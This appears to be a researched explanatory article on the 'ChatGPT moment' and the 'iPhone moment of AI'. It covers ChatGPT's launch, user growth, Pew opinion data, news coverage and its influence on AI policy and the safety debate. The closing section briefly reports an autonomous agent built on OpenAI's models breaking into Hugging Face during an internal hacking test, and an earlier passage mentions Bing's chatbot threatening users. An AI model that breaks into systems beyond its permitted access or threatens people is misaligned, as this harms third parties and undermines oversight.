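# The "ChatGPT moment" and the "iPhone moment of AI"

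## What do the two phrases mean, and where did they come from?

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. The San Francisco company OpenAI released it on 30 November 2022. Twelve days later, *The advent of OpenAI’s ChatGPT may be the most important news event* (Meyer and Murray, 2022) suggested that it might outrank the invasion of Ukraine as the news of the year. Commentators soon adopted two phrases for what had happened. "The ChatGPT moment" is the sudden rise in public and political attention to artificial intelligence that followed the release. "The iPhone moment of AI" is the claim that ChatGPT did for AI what Apple's iPhone did for mobile computing, by putting existing technology into a product that anyone could use and others could build on. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, made the second phrase famous in early 2023,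 though he did not coin it.

"ChatGPT moment" has two uses that are easily confused. It can refer to a past event, which has a date and whose size and effects can be studied. People also use it as a template for describing or predicting breakthroughs in other fields. For example, "a ChatGPT moment for robotics" means that robotics has just had, or is about to have, a comparable breakthrough. This second use is persuasive because of the original event, so it matters what kind of event that was.

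### A chat page on an existing model

ChatGPT's launch was quiet. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced it in a short Twitter thread, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) reprinted. Altman called the chatbot "an early demo" and "very much a research release". OpenAI (2022) said in its launch post that ChatGPT would be free during a "research preview" so the company could learn about the tool's strengths and weaknesses from users. Visitors found a bare web page with a single box to type in, according to 极客公园's Chinese retrospective *Chatgpt发布4周年* (2026).

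ChatGPT ran on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text which words tend to go together. OpenAI had fine-tuned it from a GPT-3.5 series model that finished training in early 2022. OpenAI said it used the same methods as for InstructGPT, an earlier model that follows written instructions, with slight differences in data collection. First, human trainers wrote conversations in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate them. Next, trainers ranked alternative replies by quality, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, to score replies. Finally, OpenAI adjusted the chatbot over several rounds so that its replies scored higher. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. On launch day, VentureBeat presented ChatGPT as another member of the GPT-3.5 series, alongside davinci-003,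 a model for developers that OpenAI had also trained with human feedback.

OpenAI's researchers took a similar view. Liam Fedus told Heaven, in *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, that the company had not wanted to "oversell it as a big fundamental advance". His colleague John Schulman said that the new model's capabilities barely differed from its predecessors' on standard benchmarks, but that it was "more accessible and usable". DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, had recently presented a similar chatbot, Sparrow, which also learned from human feedback and could search the internet. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*, DeepMind had decided not to release Sparrow for security reasons, while Google was running its own LaMDA in a test environment.

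OpenAI also nearly did not release its chatbot. Kahn (2023) reports in *The inside story of ChatGPT* that early testers did not take to it because they did not know what they were supposed to talk to it about. The company turned for a while to expert chatbots for particular professions, but lacked the data to train them, and then released the general one almost as a last resort. "None of us were that enamored by it," OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, later told Forbes. The launch was so low-key that many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice it. Others bet on how many people would use the tool in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, according to a passage from The Atlantic quoted by Willison (2023), but the tool reached a million users within five days.

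Companies like to tell stories about being surprised by their own success. Kahn notes that a cynic could point to the large funding round OpenAI was in the middle of, though OpenAI called the timing a coincidence. The betting pool is better evidence than the executives' recollections because people placed their bets before they knew the result, but the story of the pool rests on one employee's word.

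So access and interface changed far more than capability did. OpenAI's launch post shows both models responding to a request about Columbus's arrival in America in 2015. InstructGPT describes how much he enjoyed the trip, while ChatGPT points out that he died in 1506 and then answers as if the visit had happened. That is a real improvement in conversation, but a modest one compared with the public reaction. This makes the template awkward to apply to other fields, because a field could have "a ChatGPT moment" in the original sense without any new science, if somebody gave the public free and easy access to what laboratories already had. A field could also make a large technical advance without having such a moment.

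### Dating the iPhone comparison

On 21 December 2022, three weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Rowan Curran, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told VentureBeat that the iPhone's release was "the only thing that I've been able to compare it to". The argument was that the iPhone, like ChatGPT, was not the first of its kind, but its touchscreen, ease of use and apps showed the public what a handheld computer could do. VentureBeat's headline also contained the words "this ChatGPT moment", meaning only the current period. Somebody may well have used either phrase earlier, on Twitter for instance.

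Investment analysts took up the comparison in January 2023. On 17 January, just after news of Microsoft's plan to offer ChatGPT to cloud customers, *Microsoft leveraged its cloud business to access OpenAI's tech* (Carpenter, 2023) described ChatGPT as moving from novelty to "enterprise cornerstone". The next day, Timothy Horan of the investment bank Oppenheimer said that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI had created an "iPhone moment" for AI. A week later, *The upside to A.I. assistants is boundless* (Meyer and Murray, 2023) described "a Netscape or iPhone moment", defined as a breakthrough that "opens up vast new space in the public imagination". Some people were already tired of this kind of talk, and on 27 January SiliconANGLE (2023) carried a complaint that the hype cycle requires every new product to be "the next iPhone or Facebook".

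Huang used the phrase only after that, on 31 January, when answering a student's question at the business school of the University of California, Berkeley. Bank of America's analysts used it in a research note at the end of February. Prakash reported on the note on 1 March in *Artificial intelligence like ChatGPT is on the brink of an ‘iPhone moment’* and listed the analysts' reasons: wider access to data, mass adoption, fast technical development and many uses. Huang used the phrase again on 21 March in his keynote at GTC, Nvidia's developer conference.

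The phrase first appeared three months before that keynote, which people often cite as its origin, and was already common among analysts by then. GTC brought it to a much larger audience, with more than 250,000 people registered for the conference, and fixed its wording as "The iPhone Moment of AI", a section heading in Nvidia's *GTC Keynote Wrap-Up*.

### What Huang was claiming

Huang developed the comparison further than the analysts had. At Berkeley he described the iPhone as the point when the separate ideas of mobile computing "all came together in a product", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia says ChatGPT is AI's ‘iPhone moment’, but I’m not convinced*. BigDATAwire's *ChatGPT Puts AI At Inflection Point, Nvidia CEO Huang Says* (2023) quotes his keynote, in which he traced a decade of AI research leading to ChatGPT. He began with the image-recognition breakthrough of 2012, then moved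 to the transformer, the network design behind current language models, and to GPT-3, which took a million times as much computation to train as the 2012 system. This history passes over the more than two years after GPT-3's release in 2020 when the general public paid it little attention. Huang's iPhone comparison explains that delay better, because the research still lacked a product that brought it together.

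He also had the App Store in mind, where outside programmers sell software for the iPhone. He said somebody could spend a couple of weekends writing a program that others could then download. TechSpot reports that he expected the same from ChatGPT's programming interface, which would let developers connect the model to spreadsheets, presentations and photo editors. People did start building at once, and Horan had already remarked on the unofficial extensions that linked ChatGPT to Telegram, WhatsApp and Google search. It took longer for developers to be able to offer their programs inside ChatGPT. Apple unveiled the iPhone in January 2007 and opened the App Store in July 2008. OpenAI tried plugins in 2023 and a store for customised chatbots in 2024, and launched Apps in ChatGPT only in October 2025, at the event that prompted Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*.

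Huang argued that computers had become harder to program over forty years and that anyone could now do it by asking in plain language. This is the boldest part of the claim, and it has no real counterpart in the iPhone's history. "Now everyone is a programmer," he told the GTC audience. This has largely come true for people who were already programmers. 凤凰网科技's *华尔街日报：ChatGPT发布1200天，AI距离真正变革还有多远？* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that by June 2026 many software engineers only had to describe what they wanted and AI did the rest. It is harder to show that everyone else has become a programmer. 极客公园 gives 35 million weekly users for OpenAI's dedicated office and coding products, about 3% of the figure for ChatGPT as a whole. That is a poor measure, since many people ask the ordinary chatbot for code and office work is not programming, but it does not suggest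 that most users now program.

Huang had a strong commercial interest in the comparison. Nvidia makes the graphics processors (GPUs) on which companies train and run models like ChatGPT. Around the time of the Berkeley talk, TechSpot reported that Nvidia's share price had risen 33% in a month on interest in the chatbot, with forecasts of $3 billion to $11 billion in extra sales over the following year. At GTC, Huang used the phrase alongside product announcements, including a new processor for running language models and a service that rented out AI supercomputers from $36,999 a month. Three sentences after one use of the phrase in the keynote, Huang told the audience that customers needed to reach Nvidia's AI "easier and faster". This commercial interest helps explain why Huang emphasized the platform part of the comparison so heavily, though it doesn't make the comparison wrong. A new computing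 platform on the scale of the PC or the internet would mean that every company needed new hardware.

### Was it a finished product?

Matt Hanson of TechRadar objected at the time that Huang was being premature. He wrote that the iPhone arrived as "a complete vision" and that people could see straight away how it would fit into their lives, whereas ChatGPT was often wrong, needed help from its user, and left most people unsure what they would do with it. He would not have trusted an app written by ChatGPT without thorough testing, and he thought it worked best as an aid to human coders. He asked whether the iPhone would have had the same effect if Steve Jobs had shown a prototype that worked only occasionally.

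Much of Hanson's argument has aged badly. A product with 1.2 billion weekly users is evidently useful, and in software engineering AI is now much more than the supplementary tool he described. He also made the first iPhone sound more complete than it was. The App Store, one of the two achievements he credited it with, arrived with the second model, as he noted himself.

But in August 2026 Altman himself repeated the core of the objection, telling the podcaster David Senra that AI had not had its iPhone moment yet. He compared the present to the years before the iPhone, when he carried a Palm Treo, an early smartphone, and most of the necessary technology already existed. "I think this is mostly a product failure," he said, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*. Lovejoy (2026), in *AI awaiting its iPhone moment, says Altman*, took the remark as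 a lesson that Altman still had to learn from Apple.

Altman and Huang disagree less about the facts than about what counts as an iPhone moment. Huang required only that one product show everyone AI's potential and give others something to build on, which ChatGPT did early. Altman requires a complete change in how people use technology. He hasn't fully made that change himself, admitting that he still scrolls through his inbox although he has an AI agent that could do it for him. The Wall Street Journal's description of large companies fits Altman's standard better, with AI used almost everywhere for summaries and first drafts but no clear jump yet in productivity across the economy. Altman also has a commercial interest in his view, because if the iPhone moment is still to come, OpenAI's next product could be it.

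### Older moments, and a term from political science

Both phrases follow older expressions of the same form. A "Netscape moment", named after the browser that introduced most people to the web in 1994, is the point at which the public becomes aware of a new industry. The University of Richmond's *Metaphor of the Month! Netscape Moment* cites a writer who claimed one for cryptocurrency in 2021. An "ImageNet moment" is named after a contest in recognising the objects in photographs. When a neural network won it by a wide margin in 2012, the people it convinced were mostly specialists. By 2018, researchers who worked on language were announcing their own ImageNet moment. Someone who predicts "a ChatGPT moment for X" may mean a surge of public interest and use, as with Netscape, or a milestone in what the technology can do, as with ImageNet.

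Political scientists have a more exact term for part of this, "focusing event", which means a sudden event that draws public and official attention to an issue. John Kingdon used the idea to explain how problems get onto a government's agenda. Thomas Birkland later narrowed it to events that are rare as well as sudden, that do harm or point to greater harm to come, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. His cases were disasters such as earthquakes and oil spills. ChatGPT's release was sudden, and the public and policymakers heard of it together, but it was a free product that people enjoyed using. It would meet Birkland's harm condition mostly because of what it suggested about later systems, and Altman was among those who warned of that harm. Six weeks after the launch, he told an audience in San Francisco that the worst case for AI was "lights-out for all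 of us".

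## How sudden was the rise in public awareness?

A focusing event is sudden by definition, but the rise in public awareness of AI was mostly gradual. ChatGPT gained users quickly in its first two months, but most of its users came much later, and the share of Americans who felt they had heard a lot about AI rose at a fairly even pace for two and a half years. Concern rose more abruptly, with the share of US adults who were more concerned than excited about AI jumping from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. It has stayed near that level since.

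### Counting users

OpenAI itself reported that ChatGPT gained a million users in its first five days. Fortune noted that Facebook took ten months to reach a million, but the two are not directly comparable because Facebook started as a site for Harvard students.

The more famous figure, 100 million users in two months, is an outside estimate. Hu (2023) reported for Reuters, in *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base*, that analysts at the investment bank UBS used data from Similarweb, a firm that estimates web traffic, to estimate 100 million monthly users in January 2023. The daily average was about 13 million visitors, more than double the December level. UBS also estimated 57 million users by the end of December, according to ITIF's *OpenAI's ChatGPT User Base Has Grown Faster Than TikTok's or Instagram's* (2023). TikTok took about nine months to reach 100 million users and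 Instagram two and a half years, so on these numbers ChatGPT was the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

Two people with knowledge of the real figures gave the New York Times much lower numbers, more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Willison (2023) thought these far more reliable, because Similarweb uses data from browser extensions. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Daily visits should outnumber daily visitors, since one person can visit several times, but UBS estimated 13 million visitors and the newspaper's sources reported roughly five million visits. The all-time record depends on the higher estimate, but ChatGPT grew very fast by either one. Picciano, discussing the lower figure in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*, pointed out that Instagram took nearly a year to get its first 10 million users.

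OpenAI's later announcements give weekly user counts, which are easy to confuse with the earlier monthly estimate. A monthly count includes anyone who used the chatbot at least once in a month, and many of those people do not come back every week. ChatGPT's 100 million weekly users in late 2023 were therefore a larger audience than the 100 million monthly users UBS had estimated for January.

Growth after that was uneven. Big Technology's *Boom Times For ChatGPT*, which also uses Similarweb data, describes months of stagnant use in early 2024. According to Digital Watch's *ChatGPT expands reach as new features drive engagement*, the number of weekly users took nine months to double from 100 million to 200 million, then less than six months to double again, reaching 400 million in February 2025. Witt, who has written a history of Nvidia, put the number at 800 million in a New York Times essay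 just over three years after the launch. OpenAI counted 1.2 billion in September 2026, about twelve times the audience at the end of the first year.

Surveys of Americans point the same way. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) found that 18% of US adults had used ChatGPT in 2023, when its "moment" was supposedly at its height. The share rose to 23% in 2024, 34% in 2025 and 44% in February 2026, though the last increase is less certain because the wording of the question changed in 2026.

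### Awareness climbed and concern jumped

Gottfried and colleagues work at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation that has tracked American opinion on AI since before ChatGPT. Its two most relevant questions here are how much people have heard or read about AI, and whether its growing use in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. The table combines awareness figures from *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) with concern figures from Pew Research Center (2026) and Pew's latest reading on awareness.

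| Survey | Heard a lot about AI | More concerned than excited | More excited than concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| November 2021 | not available | 37% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 26% | 38% | 15% |
| August 2023 | 33% | 52% | 10% |
| August 2024 | 40% | 51% | 11% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 50% | 10% |
| February 2026 | 48% | not available | not available |
| June 2026 | not available | 52% | 9% |

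Awareness rose by 7 points in the roughly seven and a half months between the surveys of December 2022 and August 2023, or about 0.9 points a month. Over the next 22 months it rose by 14 points, or about 0.6 a month, which is somewhat slower. Concern rose by 14 points in the first interval, about 1.8 a month and twice as fast as awareness. It then fell by 2 points over the next 22 months, which could easily be sampling error. Alec Tyson of Pew told TechNewsWorld that the early rise was "a notable shift in public opinion". Pew did not ask the question between the first two surveys, so its figures don't show whether concern jumped in one month or grew evenly through the spring.

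The December 2022 survey is an imperfect baseline because Pew ran it from 12 to 18 December, about two weeks after the launch, when some respondents had surely read about ChatGPT or tried it. This matters little for concern, which was only one point higher than in November 2021, when Pew asked a similar question in slightly different words. The series has no earlier figure for awareness. If two weeks of headlines had already raised awareness to 26%, the true rise was larger and more abrupt than the table shows. But awareness may also have been rising before ChatGPT launched.

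The awareness question is also a coarse measure. In December 2022, 85% of adults had already heard at least a little about AI, according to Pew Research Center (2026), so most of the room for change was between "a little" and "a lot". People decide for themselves what counts as a lot, and may set a higher bar when AI is in the news every day. The gain of one percentage point between June 2025 and February 2026 could mean that awareness is levelling off at about half the population, but Pew also dropped a short preamble from the question that year.

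People who already knew about AI also grew more worried. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that among adults who had heard a lot about AI, concern rose from 31% to 47% between the two surveys and excitement fell from 23% to 15%. Among those who had heard a little, concern rose by 19 points to 58%. Most of this worry did not come from using ChatGPT. Even if every American who had used it in 2023 was more concerned than excited, about two-thirds of the concerned had never used it. People also did not necessarily feel threatened themselves. In another Pew survey around the same time, 63% of those who had heard of ChatGPT expected chatbots to have a minor effect or none on their own jobs.

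The national level of concern has been flat since 2023, partly because age groups moved in opposite directions. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that concern among adults under 30 rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while concern among those aged 50 to 64 fell from 59% to 47%. Concern among young adults rose 13 points around the time of ChatGPT's arrival and another 16 points after 2024, so much of the increase in this group came years after the launch. During the second rise, the share of young adults expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs also grew, from 61% to 73%. Young adults also hear the most about AI. By June 2025, 62% of them had heard a lot about it, compared with 32% of people aged 65 and over, and this gap had roughly doubled since 2022.

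Surveys in other countries cannot show how fast opinion changed, because there is only one comparable reading, but they do show that awareness varied widely between countries. *AI awareness around the world* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 34% of adults across 25 countries had heard a lot about AI, ranging from 12% in Kenya to 53% in Japan. A median of 14% had heard nothing. In *Concern and excitement about AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), a median of 34% were mainly concerned, 42% were equally concerned and excited, and 16% were mainly excited. The United States was among the most concerned countries, along with Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece. Greater awareness does not always go with greater worry. In South Korea, 39% of people who had heard a lot about AI were mainly excited, compared with 19% of those who had heard a little.

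### What people posted in the first two months

Surveys taken months apart miss what happened in between, and the best record of the first weeks is Twitter. *Winning and losing with Artificial Intelligence* (Rauchfleisch, Suarez and colleagues, 2025) analysed 3.8 million tweets about ChatGPT, posted by 1.6 million users in 117 countries between the launch and 1 February 2023. A later OpenAI model inferred users' countries and occupations from their profiles where possible, and classified each tweet as positive, neutral or negative towards ChatGPT. Its sentiment labels matched a human coder's for 87% of a test sample. About half the tweets were neutral and 31% were positive.

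The conversation built up over weeks. Only about a fifth of the users had joined after 12 days, when Pew's December survey began. Activity dipped in mid-December and picked up again in January, after news of Microsoft's investment and of a paid version. Programmers, statisticians and information security analysts were among the first to join. People whose jobs require a lot of writing joined later and were less positive. On 10 December a user described publishing a children's book made with ChatGPT and other AI tools, and writers, editors and art directors responded with many hostile tweets. Users in more individualistic countries joined earlier but were more negative, contrary to the researchers' expectations.

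The mood became more critical over the two months. Rauchfleisch and colleagues argue that this happened mainly because sceptics joined later, and that early enthusiasts did not change their minds. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The regression they cite finds lower average scores among users who joined later. It gives each user only one score, so it cannot show whether anyone changed their mind, and with only 2.4 tweets per user there was little chance of seeing such a change.

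Pew surveys a sample of the whole adult population each time, so late arrivals cannot explain its 14-point rise in concern either. Many people must have changed their answer. Many of them probably had mixed feelings at first, since the share who were equally concerned and excited fell from 46% to 36%. The Pew and Twitter findings can both be right if wider public opinion moved mostly after 1 February, when the Twitter data end.

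Rauchfleisch and colleagues are less convincing when they call the launch "a carefully staged, high-visibility occasion". Some OpenAI employees missed it. Nick Turley, who managed the product, told Witt that ChatGPT was meant as "a learning demo that we would wind down", and he expected it to last a month. The Twitter data don't look much like a staged event either, since four-fifths of the users joined after the first 12 days. OpenAI did choose to make the chatbot free and open to anyone, but users created the spectacle by sharing its replies. A surge engineered by OpenAI would mostly be evidence of good marketing, but this one caught the company by surprise, so it is better evidence that people were interested. The findings about who joined and when do not depend on whether the launch was staged.

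### What changed in the news

News coverage rose far more abruptly than the awareness people reported to Pew. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, based in the United States, Britain and India. The articles came from the six months before ChatGPT's launch and the six months after. The researchers report a tenfold rise in their abstract, but the monthly average in their data rose from 132 articles to 842, a little over sixfold. Even that may be a little high, because they found the articles through Google, which may favour recent pages. Some outlets had barely covered AI before the launch. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection came from the first six months.

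Ryazanov and colleagues then used software to label the kinds of situation described in 49,120 sentences about AI, such as a person giving a warning or a thing that might cause harm. The share of articles with at least one danger-related label rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other labels. Two annotators read 200 danger-related sentences from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31% and 67.5%.

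News readers in early 2023 saw AI described as a threat much more often than before, mainly because there were many more articles about AI and less because of this change in tone. Multiplying the shares by the monthly averages gives about 50 articles a month that touched on danger before the launch and about 380 afterwards. If the share had stayed at 37.7%, there would still have been about 320 a month after the launch.

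The dangers mentioned were mostly familiar, such as fraud, abuse and cheating in exams, but references to vague or unspecified threats from AI also roughly doubled as a share of danger-related sentences. Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people can, appeared in about 1.9% of articles both before and after, but the number of articles mentioning it rose from 15 to 100 because total coverage grew. Ryazanov and colleagues think ChatGPT almost certainly caused the increase in coverage, but they do not claim to have proved that its release changed the language. Image generators had already increased coverage of AI in the summer of 2022, with many articles about what celebrities would look like when they were old.

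### How ChatGPT became ordinary

Regular users of ChatGPT soon stopped treating it as a marvel. Dai, Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, used a program to track recurring topics in 137,154 posts made between December 2022 and November 2025 on a Reddit forum that opened the day after the launch. Predictions about what AI would do next became much rarer, as did discussions of how language models represent knowledge, and people largely stopped comparing ChatGPT with Google search. Among posts asking for help, the share asking how to use it or requesting guidance fell from 61% in January 2023 to 26% in November 2025, while the share complaining that it was not working as expected rose from 17% to 32%. Dai and colleagues call this change "domestication", a term from the study of technology for how a strange new device becomes part of everyday life.

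Reddit's users are younger, more male and better educated than the public, and its posts show what people think is worth posting rather than what they do. A topic can disappear because nobody cares about it or because everyone now takes it for granted. The second explanation is more likely here, since the number of ChatGPT users kept growing.

Emotional attachment was the main exception. Posts about using ChatGPT for therapy or companionship began to rise after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, eighteen months after ChatGPT's launch. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and users lost access to GPT-4o, at least 30% of the complaints in the following week involved such attachment. OpenAI's researchers had found that companionship and social or emotional issues accounted for only 1.9% of messages to ChatGPT.

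## Did ChatGPT's release change AI policy and attention to AI risk?

Politicians and campaigners were busy with AI in the year after ChatGPT's release. The main events of 2023 were these:

- In late January, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a resolution calling on Congress to focus on AI. ChatGPT had written it from a two-sentence prompt, which made it the first AI-generated piece of federal legislation, according to Roll Call's *Lieu, Auchincloss boldly go where AI so far has not*.
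- On 22 March, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months.
- On 15 May, Sam Altman dined with about 60 members of the House. The next day he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable models.
- On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, as did the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic.
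- On 1 and 2 November, Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China and the EU all signed its declaration, which warned of possible catastrophic harm.
- On 8 December, EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act, with new rules for general-purpose models, meaning models like ChatGPT's that people can put to many uses.

Only Lieu's resolution could not have happened without ChatGPT. The pause letter set its threshold at GPT-4, a much more capable model that OpenAI released on 14 March. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some of its early users, came out between the two. Nobody can now separate the effects of three products released within fifteen weeks. Some important AI policy also predated all three. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly because of worries about military AI.

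The AI Act is easier to examine, because there are drafts from before and after ChatGPT's release. The European Commission proposed the law in April 2021 and based it on how AI is used, with strict duties in areas such as hiring and credit scoring. Member states had noticed that models with no fixed purpose fitted badly into this scheme. On 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, their ministers adopted a version that already had provisions on general-purpose AI. ChatGPT was too recent to have inspired those provisions. The European Parliament then pushed for further rules. Under the final text, makers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and makers of the most powerful ones must also test for serious risks and report incidents. So ChatGPT probably made one chapter of an existing bill longer and stricter.

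Some evidence from before ChatGPT suggests that public interest in AI can spread to legislators. *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (Schiff, 2024) compared about five million tweets about AI by the public with messages from the two Congresses that sat between 2017 and early 2021, using time-series models to see whose attention shifted first. For AI in general, the public's attention shifted before that of Congress. When the paper examined particular themes, however, it found that the public had influence only when discussing AI's economic side, with no detectable effect from discussion of ethics. This timing doesn't prove causation, but it makes it plausible that a surge of public interest as large as that of early 2023 reached Congress.

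### More talk, much the same content

*When Politicians Talk AI* (Suter, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined speeches from 2014 to 2024 in the US Congress, the European Parliament, the Parliament of Singapore and the Swiss Federal Assembly. Discussion of AI rose steeply in all four after ChatGPT's release, driven mostly by concerns about ethics and regulation. But Anne Goldmann and Sandra Plümer found that the narratives about AI in European Parliament documents hardly changed between 2020 and 2024, according to *How the European Parliament discussed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of their work by CAIS, a German internet research institute unrelated to the Center for AI Safety. Before and after ChatGPT, the documents presented AI as something governments can steer, with many heroes and beneficiaries and a need for coordinated rules.

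Both findings can be true because one is mostly about how much politicians talked about AI and the other is about what they said. Members of the European Parliament had been working on the AI Act since 2021, so when ChatGPT arrived they already had a settled way of discussing AI and could use it more often. Concerns about ethics and regulation drove the surge, and these were long-standing themes in Europe. Politicians in the other legislatures Suter and colleagues examined also kept to national concerns, with the United States focusing on defence and Singapore on economic innovation and the workforce.

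But the law could change even if the story stayed the same. The argument that AI needs coordinated rules supported the new chapter on general-purpose models just as well as it had supported the original bill. Goldmann and Plümer's result is therefore evidence against ChatGPT having changed how the European Parliament thought about AI, but not against it having changed what the Parliament voted for.

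*Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), the largest study, covers 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. Speeches that mentioned AI, automation or related technologies rose from 1.06% of the total in 2023 to 1.70% in the first four months of 2026. The share of those speeches that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these shares gives a rise in speeches on AI and work from about 0.2% of all speeches to nearly 0.6%, which accounts for about three-fifths of the whole increase. Because the data start after ChatGPT's launch, they cannot show whether attention jumped at that point. But attention was still growing more than three years later, which a single shock in 2022 would not easily explain.

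In these later debates, politicians called for investment and adoption more often than for restraint, so a politician who talks more about AI may well want more of it. Chueri and Törnberg found that when speakers on AI and work proposed a response, 55.2% of the proposals were for investment and adoption, 21.8% were for regulation or restriction, and only 2.3% were for compensating workers who lose out. About nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear view described AI as a threat to work, while parties of the right, including the radical right, mostly described it as an opportunity. Governing parties were also more positive about AI than opposition parties of the same type.

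Politicians did not always lead the debate, either. *Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) identified 74 opinion pieces about AI published in leading Swedish newspapers between 2000 and October 2023. Three academics judged whether risk was central to each piece. Publication increased sharply from January 2023, and articles about short-term risks, such as bias in police software, increased most. Articles about long-term or existential risks increased only modestly, to a total of 11. Academics wrote 31 of the 74 pieces, more than twice as many as politicians, and no politician or computer scientist wrote about long-term risk. One mathematician wrote four of the 11 articles on it, so a single author could noticeably change the national debate about extinction. Because these numbers are small, the study is better evidence of which groups did not write about long-term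 risk than of trends over time.

### Fire alarms and open windows

People who worry about extreme risks from AI care more about which policies a politician can propose without looking foolish than about the number of speeches. This range of policies is called the Overton window, after the American policy analyst Joseph Overton. In spring 2023, researchers in AI governance began to use the term "risk awareness moment" for a point after which the relevant people are concerned enough about extreme AI risk to make extreme countermeasures possible. Such countermeasures are either far outside the current Overton window or very burdensome, like monitoring what the largest computing centres are used for. Who the relevant people are depends on the measure. An agreement between laboratories might need only their leaders to be worried, while a national law would need officials and perhaps voters to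 be worried too.

In 2017, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned about AI for more than two decades, argued that there would be no "fire alarm" for artificial general intelligence. He cited experiments in which smoke seeped into a waiting room. People sitting alone usually reported it, but people among calm strangers often stayed put. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works mainly by letting everybody know that leaving is socially acceptable, rather than by providing evidence of a fire. He expected no advance in AI to do the same, because some experts would still say after each one that the danger was decades away.

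A fire alarm is a signal, whereas a risk awareness moment is a state of opinion that people might reach suddenly, in several jumps or gradually. ChatGPT fits neither idea very well. The release of a popular free chatbot did not make it socially acceptable to panic. The extinction statement was closer to Yudkowsky's alarm. It contained no new evidence, but it showed that eminent researchers and company heads were willing to worry in public. It may have marked a risk awareness moment among them. The evidence for such a moment is weaker among the public, since the jump in concern that Pew measured was about AI in daily life, and weaker still among governments, none of which adopted the six-month pause.

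Safety advocates have disagreed since ChatGPT's release about whether it helped their cause. Those who think it did argue that people take AI risk roughly as seriously as they take powerful AI, and that regulation on the scale seen in 2023 was out of reach until the public could try the technology. Some advocates who had thought OpenAI reckless for releasing its models step by step changed their minds. OpenAI itself argued in February 2023 that gradual releases give institutions time to adapt, though in ChatGPT's case this was partly hindsight, because the company had expected little from the launch.

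ChatGPT's release drew the attention of investors and rivals as well as regulators. Microsoft put billions more into OpenAI in January 2023, and Google hurried to release its own chatbot. Some advocates thought OpenAI should have held ChatGPT back until GPT-4 was ready, which might have delayed Google by a few months. Others replied that waiting would have delayed public attention to AI by just as long. That reply seems right, but it leaves out how much faster investors moved than regulators. Investors responded within weeks, while the EU's rules on general-purpose models did not begin to apply until August 2025.

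A third complaint was that the safety community had few detailed proposals ready when politicians started asking for them. Many of its members had expected AI to go from weak to overwhelming so quickly that politics would hardly matter, and had focused on technical research. Defenders answered that the field had been tiny and that the need for a plan was obvious only in hindsight. They could also point to successes, such as the Center for AI Safety's move towards public outreach in 2022, before ChatGPT, and Britain's substantial funding for safety research. Some advocates feared that success had come too soon, and that the warnings of 2023 would look silly by 2028. AI has advanced so much since then that this fear now seems misplaced.

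Political interest in safety did fade. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic AI risks in September 2024. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. At a summit in Paris the next month, whose organisers had dropped "safety" from the title, Vice President JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Yet the EU's rules, passed while the policy window was open, survived and took effect after it had supposedly closed.

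### A second opening in 2026?

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal test of hacking ability. Four days later, in *What should the EA community be doing now*, Leong (2026) told fellow effective altruists, whose movement includes many AI safety advocates, that the incident had "blown the Overton Window right open". Leong called this an impression and warned that the opening after ChatGPT had not lasted. Replies offered anecdotes on both sides. One person said the breach was the first AI development to reach their mother, while another reported that Reddit users dismissed anyone who believed in it as a dupe of AI marketing.

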